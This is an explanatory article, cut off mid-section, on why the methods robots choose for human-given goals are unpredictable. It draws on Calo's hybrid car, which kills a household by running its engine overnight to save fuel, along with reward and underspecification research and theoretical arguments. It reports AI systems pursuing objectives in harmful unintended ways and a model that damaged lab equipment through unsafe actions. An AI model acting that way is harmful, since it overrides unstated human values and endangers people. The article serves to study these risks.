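# Unpredictability of a robot's chosen method for reaching a human-given goal

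## What does it mean for a robot to choose its own method?

Engineers commonly describe a robot as a machine that senses its surroundings, processes what it senses and acts physically on the world. Users increasingly state only a goal, the result they want, and leave the software to work out the method, the sequence of actions that achieves it. The method can then be one that nobody who built, sold or bought the robot had in mind. Such methods are often what make the robot worth having, but they can also injure people, and the law on injuries depends heavily on what somebody could have foreseen.

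*Is the law ready for driverless cars?* (Ryan Calo, 2018), a short essay in Communications of the ACM, gives a standard hypothetical example. It imagines a time when driverless cars are common and safer than human drivers. One manufacturer sells a hybrid that also adjusts its own operation to reduce its environmental impact. The designers have given it an objective function (a score to improve) of greater fuel efficiency, and leeway to experiment with how its systems operate, within the rules of the road and what passengers expect. A month or so after deployment, one car's software finds that the car is more efficient overall if it starts the day with a full battery. It therefore runs the petrol engine overnight in the garage, and everyone in the household dies of carbon monoxide poisoning. In court, the designers deny that they had any idea this would happen. They knew the car might crash,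 or run out of fuel and strand somebody, but had not thought of poisoning.

Calo, a law professor who teaches torts (civil wrongs such as causing injury), also tells the story in a news piece excerpted by Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society. That version adds that the owners forget one day to plug the car in, which is why the engine has to charge it.

### From goal to method

The designers in this story chose the goal of saving fuel. They didn't choose the method, starting the engine at night in a garage, though they did choose the leeway that allowed it.

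Many robots leave no such gap. A welding arm on an assembly line replays fixed motions that a programmer specified. In Calo, Chizeck and colleagues' panel, *Accountability for the Actions of Robots*, the roboticist Howard Chizeck describes the typical factory machine as one that runs its original programming when people push its buttons, with yellow lines on the floor to show where to stand. The law on injuries from such machines is well established. Calo told Popular Science, in *You Shouldn’t Be Afraid Of That Killer Volkswagen Robot*, that industrial robots kill about one person a year in the United States. But a worker who steps within the arm's reach is in danger from a motion its programmer could have drawn beforehand.

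*Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (Calo, 2015) gives two reasons for letting a machine choose its own method. Setting a goal and training the system to reach it takes less work than writing code for every behaviour. The system may also find a solution that no human would have reached. For example, the razor company Gillette reportedly fed some parameters into a program called a "Creativity Machine" and got back a patentable improvement to a toothbrush.

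An objective function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, which the machine tries to maximize or minimize. For the hybrid, the number might be kilometres driven per litre of fuel. Small choices in the rule can change which methods improve the score. If the rule counts all the fuel the engine burns, charging at night improves the score only when the full battery saves more fuel the next day than the engine used overnight. If it counts fuel only from when somebody gets in and drives off, charging at night improves the score every time. Calo doesn't specify the formula, but either version fits the story, and neither includes a term for the air in the house.

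A planner is software that searches for a sequence of actions before the machine takes any of them. It needs a list of available actions and a model that predicts what each would do. It tries sequences in the model, scores the predicted outcomes with the objective function, and passes on the best sequence it has found. If the battery is half empty at eleven at night, there is no mains connection and the target is a full charge by seven, starting the engine may be the only option that scores well. The designers' limits may not prevent this. A method that could kill the passengers breaks the rule about passenger expectations as a person would read it, but the software can follow that rule only as far as somebody has turned it into something the software can check.

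A policy is the rule that determines what the machine does in each situation. It is usually written as a function π that takes a situation *s* and returns an action *a*, so that *a* = π(*s*). An engineer can write a simple policy by hand, such as "if the room is below 20 degrees, turn on the heating." In a modern robot, the policy is usually a neural network, a function containing many numbers that are adjusted during training.

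One way to set them is reinforcement learning, or training by reward. The machine acts, in the world or in simulation, and a reward function returns a number. The training procedure then adjusts the policy to make choices that led to high totals more likely. Over many rounds, it pushes towards the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, E[*r*₁ + *r*₂ + …]. Nobody has to tell the machine which action was right. In its first month, the hybrid might start some mornings half charged and others fully charged. Its fuel figures are better on the full mornings, so the policy has shifted towards a full charge by the night the owners forget to plug it in.

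Few robots learn from reward alone. The Astribot Team (2025), in *Mind to Hand*, trained a model called Lumo-1, which turns images and instructions into robot motion. They trained it first on images and text, then on data from several kinds of robot, and then on recorded movements of their own two-armed robot. They added reinforcement learning only at the end, to bring the robot's actions into closer agreement with its reasoning. Training on recorded examples makes a robot more likely to use methods that people have already seen a robot use, an effect that reward alone does not have.

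People can now also give robots goals in ordinary sentences. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) interprets the scene and decides what should happen next, and a separately trained motor policy or scripted skill carries it out. Asked to clear a table, the language model might produce "pick up the cup", then "put it in the sink", and the motor policy would work out the arm movements.

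Zhang and colleagues removed the motor policy and had language models choose every motion target. Each run opened with a message that gave the instruction, a description of the task and its scoring rule, but no sequence of actions. In one task, the model had to find the object named in the instruction among several and pick it up, earning 100 points for lifting it at least 10 cm. At each turn the model received three camera views and the positions of the arms, and had to set a new target for one or both arms or give up. Software with no learned components converted the target into joint movements, and the next turn's input included how far from the target the arm had ended up. The researchers provided no ready-made "pick" or "place" command, because that would have solved part of the task outside the model.

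OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22.48% of 2,100 simulated trials across 42 tasks. It outperformed all 40 robot policies on the benchmark's public leaderboard, although those policies did not receive the same written task descriptions. Two other language models each succeeded in less than 2% of trials. The researchers stopped testing on real hardware after GPT-6 Astra repeatedly issued unsafe actions and damaged equipment. No one was injured.

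In one run, Zhang and colleagues allowed the model more moves than usual but withheld every camera view except the one from the right wrist. The model swept the right arm around to search for the object, then grasped it with the left hand. In another run, it moved the free arm's camera to see a rack that the tube in its other hand was blocking from view. Zhang and colleagues do not count the second run as a discovery, though it looks as inventive as the first, because the opening message had advised using an idle wrist camera to inspect the work area.

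### What is unpredictable, and to whom

People can mean different things when they call a robot unpredictable. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) defines unpredictability as our inability to predict, precisely and consistently, which specific actions a system will take, even if we know its goals. Much of this uncertainty about exact actions is harmless. For example, nobody minds being unable to predict the second at which a hybrid car will switch from battery to engine.

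Predicting the kind of action takes less detail than predicting its timing. Someone could have listed "runs the engine while parked and empty" among the things this car does without being able to predict the minute it would happen. The result is a separate thing to predict, and in Calo's story it has two parts. The designers aimed at better fuel economy and presumably expected to get it, but they did not expect the deaths.

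In chess, the result can be predictable even when the moves are not. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, argues in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) that a weak player who believes the champion Garry Kasparov is better than an ordinary grandmaster cannot guess either player's next move, but can predict that the game will end in one of the very many positions in which Kasparov has won. Similarly, Yampolskiy points out that the developers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, did not know what it would play on a given turn and could predict only that it would try to win. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997, according to *Chess and Informatics*, a lecture on the history of the field. The match was close enough that a forecast for any single game could only have been a probability, whereas a win against a beginner would have been almost certain.

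Yudkowsky's other example is a friend who drives you to the airport through a city you do not know. You can predict that you will arrive without being able to predict any of the turns, provided that the friend wants you to catch the flight, plans well enough and knows the roads. The prediction fails if the driver lacks that competence. GPT-6 Astra completed Zhang and colleagues' tower-building task in only 2% of trials, and in one failed attempt the arm knocked over the existing tower while reaching for the next block. On a pushing task it succeeded 60% of the time. Someone who knew the goal of the pushing task could not have predicted the moves, and could not have predicted the result very reliably either.

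Chess is also a forgiving example, because only the final position counts and the moves themselves harm no one. The hybrid's designers could know that it would save fuel without knowing what it would do in the garage. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) proposes forecasting outcomes such as success and safety instead of a system's full behaviour. One of its examples is a driverless car about to leave for the mountains in rain and fog. The car is free to choose its route and driving style, and its passengers want to know whether they will get there safely. Such a forecast seems the right thing to ask for, but the hybrid's would have had to cover the people asleep in the house, and somebody would have had to think of including them.

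In the same paper, predictability depends on who is predicting and with what means. The paper defines unpredictability as the error left by the best predictor within a given family and budget. Formally, this is the minimum, over the allowed predictors *p̂*, of the expected penalty *S*(*p̂*, *v*), where *v* is the outcome that occurs. The paper illustrates this with six imaginary driving systems, each averaging 62.5% performance. System A's failures track how winding the road is, so anyone with a map can predict them. System C's failures depend on bends and fog together, so a forecaster who looks only at the bends does worse. Simple formulas using bends and fog give little help in predicting systems E and F.

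A method is unpredictable only for a particular person, one who could not have named it in advance even knowing the goal. The hybrid's designers knew the objective function and which controls the software could operate, including the engine, but they did not know this garage. A dealer might have known little beyond the brochure. The owners knew the garage and could have noticed that the plug was out, but they had no reason to think that a parked car would start itself. A guest in the spare room knew none of this. Predictability also depends on the date. On the day of sale the car had no history to study, but a month later an engineer with access to its logs might have noticed the drift towards full batteries.

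A court would probably treat the deaths as a matter of product liability, the law that holds makers and sellers responsible for injuries their products cause. A claim could rest on negligence, which is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care, or on strict liability, which applies even if the defendant took reasonable care. Calo's 2015 article explains that in the United States, people injured by products they buy can generally rely on strict liability against a commercial seller. Both kinds of claim involve foreseeability, which is whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated harm of this kind. It matters to negligence because nobody can take care against a danger that nobody could anticipate. Calo's 2018 essay notes that it also matters under strict liability, where courts still require the injured side to show that the defendant could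 foresee at least the category of harm. The car is a hard case because its designers foresaw crashes and empty tanks, but the family died of something else. A court could describe the cause as exhaust poisoning, which is a familiar danger of petrol engines, or as an engine that started itself at night to charge a battery, which is not.

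## Why can designers not work out the method beforehand?

The hybrid's designers wrote its objective function, chose which controls the software could operate and could read all of its code, but they could not predict what it would do when unplugged in a garage. Six causes can produce this unpredictability. Some arise in any machine that searches for its own method, and others only once the machine learns, leaves the factory or draws random numbers.

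### Search

The designer of a planner writes a test for success, and the software searches for a sequence of actions that passes it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the standard model of AI, in which people define the objective and, as he writes in *If We Succeed* (2022), "the machine does the rest". The designer does not write the sequence of actions that the planner returns.

Designers also cannot find the method by checking every possible plan. If a robot has 10 possible actions at each step and a task takes 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible plans. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need 10¹¹ seconds, or a little over 3,000 years.

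The planner can't check them all either, so it takes shortcuts. If the first five actions drive the arm into a wall, it can drop all 10¹⁵ plans that begin that way after a single check. It can also estimate how far each unfinished plan is from the goal and extend the most promising ones first. Shortcuts like these can cut the work to seconds, but which plans survive depends on where the walls and objects happen to be. A designer with the same code and the same room could in principle follow every step. That would just be running the program by hand, though, and it is much easier to run the planner and look at the answer. (Whether a quicker way to predict the answer must always exist is a mathematical question, which the next section takes up.)

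Reinforcement learning is also a search, over policies instead of plans. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm on several assembly tasks. For each task, the user had to supply only an object to move, the positions that counted as success and a workspace. Every task used the same reward function, which gave points for finishing, bringing the object closer to its goal and keeping the gripper near the object, and took points away for jerky or unsafe movements. The researchers started the practice runs from many arrangements, with the object on the table, in mid-air, in the gripper or almost in place, but did not specify how to get from one to another.

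To put a drawer into a cabinet, a person would probably grip the drawer and slide it in. The trained policy flipped the drawer repeatedly, without ever getting a stable grip, and then pushed it in. With a table leg, the policy picked it up, pressed it against the table to get a better grip and then twisted it into its hole. The reward function was the same in both cases, so nobody could have predicted from reading it which object the robot would flip and which it would grasp.

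### Gaps in the goal

Scores rarely cover everything people care about, so a surprising way of putting a drawer into a cabinet can do harm. Imagine a robot that has to cross a room with a vase in the way and loses one point for every second it takes. Going round the vase takes 12 seconds and scores −12, while knocking it over takes 8 seconds and scores −8, so the robot breaks the vase.

A designer who thinks of vases can subtract a penalty *p* for breaking one. The direct route then scores −8 − *p*, which is worse than the detour's −12 only if *p* is more than 4. A penalty of 5 works until somebody moves the sofa and the detour takes 20 seconds. The penalty then has to be more than 12. The designer needs a penalty that works in every room, and one for each other thing that might be in the way, such as a sleeping cat or a wet floor.

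Russell (2014) makes the general point in *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment on the website Edge.org. When an objective depends on only some of the variables in a situation, a system that optimises it will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those. In the hybrid's case, that variable was the level of carbon monoxide in the house.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modelled a person who values *L* attributes of the world, each with a lowest possible value, where limited resources force trade-offs among them. The robot's objective counts only *J* of these attributes, where *J* is smaller than *L*. They proved that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, spend the freed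 resources on an attribute that counts and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that such a state need not be bad for the person, but they prove separately that, under further conditions, it is arbitrarily bad provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Both results assume a robot that keeps optimising to the limit, which a robot with a modest task may never do. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, questions Russell's claim on similar grounds, saying that it is less obvious when the variables in the objective need only reach plausible values instead of the highest or lowest possible. A robot that only had to cross the room within 15 seconds would gain nothing by either breaking or sparing the vase, since both routes would be fast enough.

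The theorem is also of limited use for prediction. It implies that something left out of the objective will suffer, but a designer who could list everything left out could have included those things in the objective.

### Many policies with the same score

When both routes pass the test, something else must determine which one the robot takes. The same is true of which model training produces. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data, which are examples the developers set aside for testing, of the same kind as the training data.

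One example is a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*, where β is how fast the disease spreads and *D* is how many days a person stays infectious. Suppose the data show growth of 0.2 per day. β = 0.3 with *D* = 10 and β = 0.7 with *D* = 2 fit that rate equally well, but about 30% of the population is infectious at the peak in the first case and less than 5% in the second. Early data cannot distinguish these cases, so the forecast depends on something arbitrary, such as the fitting software's starting value.

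Neural networks have far more adjustable numbers than this, which leaves more room for the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the network's starting values. The classifiers scored almost the same on the standard test, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A classifier's score on the ordinary pictures did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated ones.

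Many robots now have this problem because they run on large trained networks. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) surveys the main type, which takes camera images, a written instruction and usually the robot's joint positions, and outputs a "chunk" of several future actions. Some of these models first produce a subtask in words and then the movements for it. Developers train them largely on recordings of people operating robots by remote control, and nobody writes down what the robot should do in a given situation. Training adjusts the models' parameters, which number between 3 and 7 billion in most recent models.

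*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) tests how well error on held-out data predicts what such policies do on a real robot. A low-cost robot arm had to pick up a green ball from between two red ones and drop it in a basket. Four copies of a model called SmolVLA, trained on the same 200 demonstrations with different seeds, had held-out errors within about 1% of one another. On the real arm, the copies started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten runs. In most of the other runs, the arm stayed where it was.

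The held-out demonstrations could not have revealed this, because the person giving them always moved. Cowling's results point to a likely reason for it in another type of policy. Many recordings began with a pause, and cutting these pauses raised that policy's success from 2 of 40 runs to 34 of 70. Before the cut, this type had the lowest held-out error in the study but succeeded in only 3 of 110 runs. Part of that mismatch comes from scoring different policies over different lengths of time. Developers also can't simply reuse a seed that worked well, because *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), the study that produced these policies, found that no SmolVLA seed was consistently better across training sets of different sizes.

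The random seed can also change which method a policy learns. When Yin and colleagues trained policies to put a peg in a hole, some policies dropped the peg above the hole and caught it again at a better angle. This worked in simulation, but it needed precise timing and was prone to fail on real hardware.

Larger models may reduce the problem without removing it. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that larger language models trained with different seeds came to make similar predictions again late in training, while smaller models never did. But *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three training runs of a 35-billion-parameter model that differed only in seed. The average length of the model's reasoning varied only from 132 to 152 words between runs, but the share of replies that lacked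 the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%.

### New surroundings

A robot's designers also cannot foresee where it will be used. Several research groups have measured the effects of changing the surroundings in LIBERO, a common set of simulated tasks for robot arms. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered the scenes in seven ways, including lighting, object layout and camera angle. Success rates fell from 95% to below 30% after modest changes to the camera's viewpoint or the arm's starting position.

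Newer models do better, though unevenly. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports on a model that succeeded in 96.75% of the standard tasks and 80.03% of 10,030 altered versions. It did worst, at 61%, when the arm started from a different position. The model in *ΔWAM* (2026) succeeded 96.2% of the time with that change, but only 60.9% of the time when the camera moved, about 15 points behind the best competitor. A buyer who knew that one model copes with a new starting position could not assume that another does. These success rates also don't show what the arm did when it failed.

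Moving from simulation to a real workbench can matter even more. Yin and colleagues' camera-guided policy for the drawer succeeded 84% of the time in simulation but 15% on the real arm. A run on the real arm counted as a failure only if a person had to step in. Small errors in controlling the arm were enough to make the flip fail.

A robot's surroundings also include people and other machines, which react to it. *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions* (Kowert, 2017) describes a hypothetical driver who recognises a self-driving car by its brand and swerves towards it for fun, to see what it will do. The car dodges into the next lane and hits somebody else. A designer may also not know the policy of another machine that the robot meets, which may not have existed when the robot went on sale. Two delivery robots that meet in a corridor might keep stepping aside and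 blocking each other indefinitely, even though each passed its own maker's tests. If the machines compete, being hard to predict can even be an advantage. Russell cites the eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort, who observed that a rational player may have to act at random to avoid being second-guessed.

### Learning that continues after sale

Some machines keep learning after they are sold. Kowert compares this to coaching, and argues that developers cannot predict how such a system will solve problems and that they lose control of it after the sale. In another of Kowert's hypotheticals, a robot butler learns from a racist owner, then mistakes a Black delivery driver for a burglar and attacks him. The developer knew how the butler learned but not what this owner would teach it. The hybrid is a milder example of this, since its fuel records depended on when one family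 drove and whether they remembered to plug it in.

Robots can now practically learn from use, but usually with the developer still involved. In their survey, Kadam and Parsa describe RECAP, which retrains a policy on demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and corrections by experts. Its developers tried it on tasks that included folding laundry and making espresso. On the hardest tasks, it more than doubled the rate of work and roughly halved failures. Because the retraining happens offline, the developer can test each new version before releasing it. Nobody could do this with a car that adjusts itself in the owner's garage. Even without retraining, a robot's behaviour can depend on its history. MemER, also in the survey, stores selected images from the past several minutes and uses them to choose the next subtask.

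### Chance and small differences

Many current robot models start from random numbers each time they produce a movement. *ScaleVLA* (2026) describes a common technique for this called flow matching. During training, the software mixes a recorded chunk of actions *A* with random noise ε to get (1 − τ)ε + τ*A*, where τ runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (all recording). The model learns the direction *A* − ε, which leads from the noise to the recording. In use, it starts from fresh noise and follows the learned direction in four steps to a new chunk of actions. On the LIBERO benchmark, each chunk has 16 actions, and the robot carries out eight before the model produces another chunk.

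If half of the demonstrations pass a cup on the left and half pass it on the right, the average of the two routes goes straight into the cup. A model that starts from noise can avoid this by producing one route or the other, but nobody can say which until it draws the random numbers.

Developers can avoid this kind of chance. With the same input and settings, the starting noise alone determines the chunk (*Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation*, 2026). An engineer who had saved the noise and the inputs could therefore reproduce the movement afterwards. A developer could also use the same noise every time. The design in *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) starts from the robot's most recent actions instead of noise.

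Removing the noise would not make a real robot repeat itself exactly, because its cameras never take quite the same picture twice. Small differences can matter a good deal. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) gives results for GR00T N1.7, a robot model from the chip company Nvidia, under disturbances of three strengths. As typing errors in the instruction got worse, success fell from 61% to 42.5%. As errors in the reported position of the gripper grew, it fell from 59.5% to 16.5%. As disturbance from distracting objects increased, success rose from 72% to 81.5%, which most people would not have guessed.

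Early differences can also grow, since each movement changes what the robot sees next. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* gives a rough idea of the combined effect on the ball-picking arm. When the same trained policies ran again from the same ball positions, the arm succeeded in 39 of the 56 cases where it had succeeded before and in 23 of the 44 where it had failed. Seeing one run succeed therefore helped only a little in predicting the next.

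### Which causes would more testing reduce?

Testing works best against surprises that come from search or from gaps in the goal, as long as the test resembles the place where the robot will be used. One trial in a room with a vase shows what the robot does to vases, but someone has to put the vase there, or at least look at more than the score afterwards. Testers who plugged the hybrid in every night for a month would never have seen its engine start, though they might have if they had left it unplugged for one night with a low battery.

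The right kind of testing can also deal with underspecification. Cowling scored the policies on 13,372 held-out frames but learned more about SmolVLA's seeds from running each one ten times on the arm, so more held-out data would not have helped. The tests also have to use the policy that will be sold, because another policy trained by the same procedure may behave differently.

When chance and small differences affect what a robot does, testing shows how often it behaves in a given way. Ten runs suggest that a policy starts about six times in ten, but they don't show whether it will start next time. A frequency is enough for many purposes. A manufacturer deciding whether to sell a robot needs to know how often it drops things more than which cup it will drop. However, rare failures take many runs to find.

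Testing before sale is least useful for dealing with changes that happen afterward. Testers can check what happens when the camera is moved, because somebody has already thought of that, but they cannot include a competitor's robot that does not exist yet. If the robot keeps learning, it may no longer use the policy that was tested. Only checks that continue after the sale could keep up with such changes, and a later section covers how well those and other remedies work.

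### Not knowing why and not knowing what

A system can be unpredictable without being opaque, though people often blame unpredictability on opacity, the difficulty of telling why a system did what it did. For example, an engineer can read the code of the planner with 10²⁰ possible plans and, once it has chosen a plan, see exactly why, but could not have named that plan in advance.

*Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) describes training several policies on the same expert's behaviour and checking that they all behaved identically in the test setting, even though they differed internally. An observer could predict what each policy would do in that setting without knowing how it chose its actions.

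Some robot models now write out their reasoning, but the text may give a fair idea of the next subtask and still leave out how the arm will move to complete it. A sentence such as "pick up the cup" covers many separate movements. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) argue in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* that one step of written reasoning can span many chunks of action while being only weakly tied to the movement needed now.

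Opacity makes prediction harder when conditions change. Fei and colleagues found that some robot models tended to ignore their instructions completely. Someone who watched such a robot pick up the right object whenever asked would naturally conclude that it was following the request. Their predictions would be correct until they asked for something else in the same scene.

Explaining an accident is also easier than predicting it. An engineer could probably use the hybrid's logs to explain the deaths in an afternoon, but those logs were empty on the day it was sold.

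## Is the method unpredictable in principle?

Most of these causes are practical. Designers with more time, better tests and a longer list of what people care about would meet fewer surprises. Some writers argue instead that predicting a machine's method is logically or mathematically impossible. If they are right, it would be hard to blame a designer for failing to foresee it.

### Can a machine surprise its programmer?

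The argument is older than electronic computers. In the 1840s, the English mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that it "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform" and denied that it could originate anything. But she did not think its users would always know the answer beforehand. She pointed out in the same notes that the engine could solve a formula nobody had worked out, as long as somebody knew the series of operations to go through.

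In a paper on whether machines can think, Turing (1950) quotes her remark and discusses a variant of it, that a machine can never take us by surprise. Machines often surprised Turing, one of the founders of computer science, and he blamed his own hurried calculations. For example, he might assume that the voltage at two points was the same, then forget the assumption by the time he finished the experiment. In his view, people who think that machines cannot surprise us assume that anyone who learns a fact sees all its consequences at once. The hybrid's designers presumably knew that petrol engines give off carbon monoxide, that the software could start the engine and that people keep cars in garages, but nobody had put these facts together.

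More calculation would have prevented surprises of this kind. Learning does not change that in principle. Turing explains that the rules describing how a machine reacts to any possible history stay fixed, and learning changes only less basic rules. In the hybrid, the training procedure would stay the same while the charging habits changed, so someone with the procedure and the full history could work out the habits. In practice, Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to know very little about what was going on inside it and to predict its behaviour only to some extent.

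Another version of Lovelace's point is that a machine cannot outdo its designer, because it can select only what the designer built it to select. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who also built machines, argued in *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?* (1952) that a machine that uses information from its own experience can end up with more "design" than its designer put in, because its environment supplies the rest. Ashby (1956) uses a telephone call to show how selection can grow in this way. A caller who knows two plumbers, Brown and Green, and decides on Green has made one bit of selection. A secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, which is log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits. The caller's decision determines which number the secretary dials, but the caller never has to know the number.

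Ashby had built a machine on this principle, the Homeostat. It had four boxes of components that acted on one another, and each box had a needle. The machine kept changing its settings until all four needles were stable in the centre. Ashby supplied about 300,000 combinations of settings from a table of random numbers and had not foreseen in detail which would work.

By 1960, Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written a program that learned to play checkers (draughts). He reported that a computer could learn to play better than the person who wrote its program after only 8 or 10 hours of play. The program started with the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that might matter. Samuel didn't specify how much weight to give each feature, or even whether it was good or bad.

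The mathematician Norbert Wiener, founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), took such programs as a warning. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) described how they score a position by weighting factors such as the number of pieces and their mobility, then adjust the weights to fit the games they have won. Opponents found the tactics, and sometimes the weights, original. Wiener accepted that people might be able to understand any machine they built "sooner or later", but he worried that they could take until years after the machine had acted. Even a driver who knows how a car works may react too late to avoid hitting a wall.

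Samuel disagreed in the same journal, Science, that September. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and that, malfunctions aside, it puts out only what someone has put in (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules. He still held this view two decades later. Commenting on an earlier paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) complained of people "flaying the computer for man's failings" and called Wiener's later fears largely unjustified.

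Samuel's point was that his program's moves came from what he had written, which was the rules, the list of features and the learning procedure. He can hardly have meant that he could predict the moves, since the program could beat him. Wiener was concerned with whether anyone could predict them in time. Both can be right, because deriving the moves from what Samuel wrote takes the kind of calculation that Turing admitted to skipping.

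### The argument from superior skill

Samuel's program suggests a more general argument. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge observed that authors have trouble writing about intelligences greater than their own. Yudkowsky developed this into a claim about prediction. Suppose that a machine plays chess better than you do, and that you can predict its move in any position. You could then play exactly as well as the machine by always making the move you expect from it. But it plays better than you do, so you cannot predict all of its moves.

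*Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, a website to which Yudkowsky contributed, gives Deep Blue as an example. Its programmers necessarily gave up the ability to intuit its exact moves in advance when they made it play chess better than any human.

The argument shows only that you must get some moves wrong. If you predicted 95% of the machine's moves correctly, and your errors were independent, you would get all 40 moves of a game right about 13% of the time (0.95⁴⁰).

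Some moves are also much easier to predict than others. *Scoping the Mind With Turing's Chess Machine*, a set of slides on how closely human players' moves match a computer's, estimates the probability of a move from how its value compares with the alternatives and from the player's rating. A match with the computer's choice means much more when many moves are nearly equal than when one clearly stands out. A beginner can predict that a champion will take an undefended queen, but when five moves are about equally good, even a stronger player may not know which one the champion will choose.

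In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky notes that an AI can be less competent than people overall and still be unpredictable, because it might search a part of the problem that people find hard to handle. The policy that flipped a drawer into its cabinet fits this description. It could do almost nothing else, yet its designers did not specify or foresee the flip.

### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy presents the argument as a proof by contradiction about superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. By definition nobody is, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

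The weak step in the proof is the inference that anyone who can make the same decisions as the machine must be as smart as the machine. A clerk with a copy of a chess program on a laptop can predict every move the program will make, and could win tournaments by secretly playing those moves, without becoming a good chess player. The proof therefore has to assume that the person predicts without help from anything as capable as the machine.

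Yampolskiy's conclusion is also narrower than the word "unpredictability" suggests. Someone who cannot predict every decision may still predict most of them, and he accepts that statistical predictions can be better than random. A system can also be smarter than everyone overall and still make some decisions that are easy to guess, as when a superintelligent chess player has only one legal move.

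Yampolskiy later helped assess the proof. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, list dozens of impossibility results and mark whether each has been proved. They mark the unpredictability of superhuman AI as proved but "not rigorous", and question the definition of "superhuman".

Yampolskiy also suggests measuring unpredictability as Bayesian surprise, which compares a predictor's beliefs before and after seeing the machine's behavior. The usual formula is Σ P(*h*|*d*) log₂ [P(*h*|*d*)/P(*h*)], summed over the hypotheses *h*, where P(*h*) is the probability the predictor gave *h* before the observation *d*, and P(*h*|*d*) is the probability afterward. If a designer thinks there is a 1% chance that the hybrid will ever charge itself by running its engine while parked, and then sees it happen, the surprise is log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. For a designer who had put the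 chance at 50%, it would be 1 bit. Yampolskiy's rule of thumb is that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the machine, but these two designers could be equally intelligent and know different things about the car.

### Predictions that the proof allows

Someone with a copy of a program can predict outputs that an observer without one cannot. Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer that took a sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict what it would return for a new number. Turing, who had the program, could have predicted any output by running it beforehand.

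Brcic and Yampolskiy class problems like the outsider's as limits on induction, or inferring a general rule from examples. They also put the "no free lunch" theorems in this class, which imply that if all possible problems were equally likely, every method of learning from examples would do equally well on average. In most of life, some rules are much more likely than others, so people can learn from experience. But a programmer can make a rule as arbitrary as they like, and an outsider who sees only its outputs may have no basis for inferring it. Even the manufacturer's copy of a robot's software is not enough to predict the robot's method, because the copy must also receive the same inputs, stored history and random numbers as the original.

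Some predictions do not need a copy. In Yudkowsky's airport example, the passenger could predict the arrival without knowing the turns. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar point in a reply to Vinge, which Yampolskiy quotes. Bostrom argued that people could predict a good deal about a world run by superintelligences from the values their makers gave them, since the machines would be very good at bringing about what they valued. This assumes the makers succeed in giving them those values, and whether they will succeed is also hard to predict.

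People can also predict what a machine will not do. The physicist Michael Nielsen, in another reply that Yampolskiy quotes, pointed out that the laws of physics exclude some possibilities however intelligent a machine is. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) gives the example of a novice playing against a strong chess program. The novice cannot imagine every move the program might make, but knows that it will not knock the board over, because it has no arm. A chess-playing robot might well do so, and to rule that out the novice would need to know the reach and strength of its arm.

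### Can one program check all the others?

Computer science has impossibility theorems that hold regardless of anyone's intelligence. The best known concerns the halting problem, which is to determine whether a program will eventually stop on a given input or run for ever. Turing proved that no program can do this correctly for every program and input.

Suppose someone had written such a checker, *H*. They could then write a program *D* that takes the text of any program *P*, uses *H* to check whether *P* stops when given its own text, and does the opposite of what *H* returns. When *D* is given its own text, it runs for ever if *H* returns "stops", and stops if *H* returns "runs for ever". *H* is wrong either way, so it cannot be a correct checker.

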